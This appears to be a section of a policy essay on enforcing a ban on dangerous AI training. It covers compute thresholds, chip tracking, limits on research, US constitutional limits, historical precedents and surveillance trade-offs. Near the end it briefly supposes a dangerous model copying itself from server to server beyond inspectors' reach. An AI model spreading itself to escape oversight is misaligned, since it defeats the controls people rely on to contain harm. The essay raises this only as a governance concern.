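*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, assumes that people will get around any single control. It proposes combining compute thresholds, restrictions on how people use finished models, and checks on who rents computing power in the cloud, because evading all three at once is harder than evading one. MIRI's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also says that a government may need the power to limit inference, and possibly research, as well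 as to cap training. Extra controls don't help much, however, if they all depend on the same incomplete list of chips.

Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, whether or not they later adopt a ban. New chips could carry a tamper-resistant mechanism that confirms their location, and they would stop working if the mechanism were switched off. Governments could also discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. Barnett argues for acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and governments might realise they had passed that number only when it was too late.

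## How intrusive would enforcement have to become?

The fewer chips someone needs to break a limit, the more people a government has to watch. The H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. If it averages 40% of that speed during training, its output in a year is

989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds = about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 8,000 chips for a year, a run of 10^24 takes 80, and a run of 10^23 takes eight. The training times in the previous section are shorter because MIRI assumed a faster number format and 50% use, which makes each chip about 2.5 times as productive.

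### When eight chips are enough

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a catastrophically dangerous model. For illustration, the table assumes that it takes 10^26 FLOP today. It uses the formula from the second section to show how many years pass before a smaller group of chips could train such a model in one year. The chip costs use the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

| H100s running for a year | Cost of the chips | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
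|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | $250 million | today | today | today | today |
| 80 | $2.5 million | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 8 | $250,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | $31,000 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

If nobody has trained the dangerous model yet, the 3x and 6x columns are the better guide, because the two faster rates describe catching up with an existing model.

At first, inspectors would deal only with companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. Once 80 chips are enough to train a banned model, inspectors would also have to know what university departments and small firms were running. Eight chips fit in one server, which could stand in any office. Soon after one H100 is enough, ordinary hardware would be too. A gaming card that did a sixth of the work of an H100 would be enough 1.6 years later at the slowest rate and about five months later at the fastest.

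MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If training becomes 3x more efficient each year, they could train the dangerous model in this example after 5.7 years, or after 2.2 years if the rate is 16x. Scher and colleagues say the limit may have to drop to eight chips, which would delay this by less than eight months at the slower rate and three months at the faster one.

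Someone could also connect many small clusters over the internet and train one model on all of them. The draft would count these as a single large cluster, but inspectors would first have to notice the connection. If this kind of training becomes practical, Barnett writes, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, make the permitted clusters smaller, ask intelligence agencies to find the operators, or have internet providers look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. Looking for those patterns would mean examining the traffic of customers who had nothing to do with AI.

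Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They would restrict research instead, so that the training limit never has to fall low enough to cover those computers.

### Watching researchers instead of computers

If nobody found better methods, a model that takes 8,000 chips today would still take 8,000 in ten years, and small computers would stay harmless. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. That is far fewer people than own a gaming computer, but limits on research would affect them much more. A researcher who found a cheaper way to train general-purpose models could not publish it, present it at a conference or teach it to students.

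Inspectors would also have to judge ideas before anyone knew whether they worked. When progress is gradual, governments can see the compute requirement falling and adjust the limit, but a single invention can lower the requirement suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by 7.2x, about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry about an entirely different approach to AI that needs few chips. Inspectors could not rely on the size of an experiment to decide which work to examine, because about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took no more compute than GPT-2.

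Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments may also be as unwilling to open secret research programmes to foreign inspectors as they are to open military data centres. Barnett adds that tracking people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

Secrecy would also make it harder to tell whether the ban was still needed. Fist and colleagues want AI companies to publish more about what drives progress, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail. They argue that this would help outside experts judge the risks of automated research, and would exempt only some new breakthroughs from publication. Under a research ban, outsiders would have to rely more on what companies and inspectors chose to tell them.

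### Would American courts allow it?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, is a greater obstacle to limits on research than to limits on chips. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might treat both. The paper raises doubts about research limits even though it supports restricting dangerous AI and Aaron Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty.

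Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train a model under the First Amendment, because people write, read and discuss them. They think a model's weights are probably not protected, because weights are numbers that instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to other people. The First Amendment does not cover hardware. Limits on chips are therefore easier to defend in court than limits on ideas, although Mark and Scher warn that courts might also object to an outright ban on development.

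If a government classified AI research, it would be blocking publication in advance, which American lawyers call a prior restraint. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher conclude from the case that a government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

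Most AI papers would fall far short of that test. A method that cuts training compute by 20% is worth about ten weeks of progress if training efficiency improves 3x a year. Any disaster would depend on many further steps by other people, so a court could hardly call the damage immediate. The test also applies to each paper separately, even though the harm comes from hundreds of them combined.

Licensing has a better chance in court. A government may require approval in advance if it sets clear standards, decides promptly, lets applicants go to court and accepts the burden of justifying a refusal. In national security cases, courts have also allowed restrictions based on less certain dangers. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think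 a similar argument could support restrictions on releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons.

Limits on hardware are the most likely to survive in court, but they are also the ones that better training methods weaken. An international agreement would not solve this, because a treaty can't override the Constitution.

### What happened with earlier restrictions

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technology before, with mixed results.

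| Restriction | What it controlled | How well it held | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | plutonium and highly enriched uranium | nine states have nuclear weapons, but no other group is known to have had one | a bomb does not need a third as much material each year |
| Nuclear secrets | research results and weapon designs | delayed some rivals by a few years | much AI research is already public |
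| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | certain experiments that combine genes from different organisms | biologists waited until they had agreed on safety rules | little commercial pressure, and a pause of months |
| Cryptography exports, 1990s | encryption software | the US dropped most controls by 2000 | encryption software runs on any computer |

The controls on nuclear material have worked best, and they have required a great deal of monitoring. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But almost all of this surveillance is of industrial sites, and ordinary people never notice it. Controls on large data centres could be similar as long as dangerous models still take thousands of chips to train. If uranium became much easier to enrich, nuclear controls would come under the same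 pressure as a compute limit. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this as a reason to discourage research into laser enrichment, which could make secret plants smaller.

Secrecy did less to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues held back several papers, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Bostrom cites a historian's judgement that without spies it would have taken only a year or two longer. In 1979 an American court stopped The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject.

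The cryptography controls show how hard it is to restrict a method that people can write down. The US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, sued because the rules prevented him from publishing or teaching it freely. A district court agreed that his software was speech. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. A more efficient training method would be harder to control than uranium because, like Snuffle, it can be described in a few pages that anyone can copy. Using the method still takes chips, so a limit on hardware could work even though the cryptography controls didn't.

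The recombinant-DNA pause is the most encouraging case for people who hope scientists will restrain themselves. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of them under safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of its funding in 1976. The agency relaxed the rules as experience showed the danger was smaller than feared. But biologists gave up only a few months of work and had few products to sell, so they sacrificed much less than AI researchers would by stopping for ten years.

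### Surveillance, power and lost benefits

Opponents of a ban object that even one that works would delay AI's benefits. Villasenor expects AI to improve drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and education, to make legal help available to more people, and to bring benefits nobody can yet foresee. In one example in the sixth section, a two-year cap put developers about 14 months behind. If a medicine that would save 10,000 lives a year also arrived 14 months late, nearly 12,000 people would die who could have lived. Nobody would know who they were, so politicians would be under little pressure to consider these deaths.

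MIRI's draft would reduce the loss of benefits people already expect from AI by keeping existing models in use and exempting safe applications such as medical technology. It would protect unexpected benefits less, because officials can't exempt a use nobody has thought of, and some discoveries may come from the general-purpose models the draft prohibits.

The draft's details also lend some support to fears about civil liberties. Anyone who develops AI above the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence, whatever their actual aim. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need to change to exclude spellcheckers. They would also allow lighter inspections at sensitive military and intelligence sites. This concession may be the only way to get governments to agree, but a university could then face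 closer scrutiny than a spy agency with far more chips.

A government that approves every large training run could favour its friends or stop projects its critics rely on. If it licensed a few companies instead, those companies would gain power too. Fist and colleagues therefore reject any new regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few firms.

The enforcement apparatus may also be hard to dismantle. MIRI's draft might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over many years and agree that their methods work, but they add that world leaders may also want to solve unemployment and the concentration of power first. Those are good aims, but a government could always find a reason to continue in such a list. Even for the six-month pause proposed in 2023, Villasenor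 predicted that some people would ask for an extension as the end approached. A fixed end date would prevent indefinite extension, but it could also lift the restrictions suddenly, before anyone had solved the problem.

Scher and colleagues answer that people who fear authoritarian rule should fear the present course more. They acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training, and they would limit abuse by defining the inspectors' authority narrowly, sharing control among countries and making the process transparent. But if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they say, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive to people who think superintelligence may arrive soon, but those who doubt that will compare the treaty with ordinary life rather than with rule by a few AI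 executives, and will find the treaty much worse.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom offers the best-known argument that extreme surveillance might one day be justified. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't undo an invention, so they can only hope the urn contains no black ball.

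As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government might close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and arresting them afterwards would not prevent the destruction. He argues that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to be able to deal with any invention of this kind.

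The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will reach a level at which devastation is extremely likely unless the world has much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. Bostrom defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's people dying, the world economy shrinking by more than half for over a decade, or something equally bad. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance, but insists that any final judgement would have to consider them.

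A dangerous AI model that anyone could train at home might be what Bostrom calls a black ball. He thinks halting all technology would be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A ban on large models could be part of such a policy if governments used the time it gained to build defences. Without research limits or adequate defences, his argument implies that governments would have to monitor home computers.

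In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has seen no data showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that people make bad policy when they reason from very unlikely, extreme cases. For AI, researchers have measured a clear fall in the compute needed for a given capability. They have no comparable measurement of how much harm a small group could do with that capability, and Bostrom's thought experiment can't provide one.

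Other critics think researchers could recommend measures that do more harm than good, a danger that *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter on the study of human extinction, calls "response risk". Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether policies meant to protect humanity from extinction would do so or would extend some people's power across the globe.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković argues that researchers should map possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, rather than treat invention as a blind draw. A mechanic similarly knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. This would help with AI only up to a point, because developers can't yet predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

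Ćirković also fears that harsh surveillance would create the people it is meant to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. The effect is believable, though a novel is not evidence for it. It may not add much risk, however. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because a handful might be enough to cause it. If so, doubling the number would presumably not raise the risk by much more than that.

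### Would early limits avoid harsher ones?

The best practical argument for strict limits now is that they would affect few people. Hardly any individuals own more than 16 H100s, and the dangerous model in the example above still requires 8,000. Barnett expects early tracking of chips to cost relatively little.

Supporters add that a government can repeal a mistaken ban, while nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it. This is true of the model, but repeal would not undo all the harm of a ban. It would not bring back people who died waiting for a medicine, and an established surveillance agency may resist being closed. The argument depends on the possible harm from a model being much larger, as human extinction would be, and likely enough to take seriously.

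Waiting could also force governments to do much more. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch even the small clusters that can run it. If the model could copy itself from server to server, ordinary inspections might not be enough. Barnett cites a RAND report that explores disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the internet, though even those measures might fail.

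Suppose monitoring large data centres now places a burden of one unit on society, and monitoring small computers later would place a burden of 20. If the early measures made the later ones unnecessary, they would be worthwhile as long as the chance of needing the later ones was above 5%. But they may not make them unnecessary, because at 3x a year, the number of chips in the example falls to eight in about six years whether or not governments are tracking the large data centres. Governments would have a few years of fairly unobtrusive enforcement, which they could use to prepare defences or learn to build AI safely. If those years were not enough, they would have to police research or inspect small computers, or the limit would stop working.
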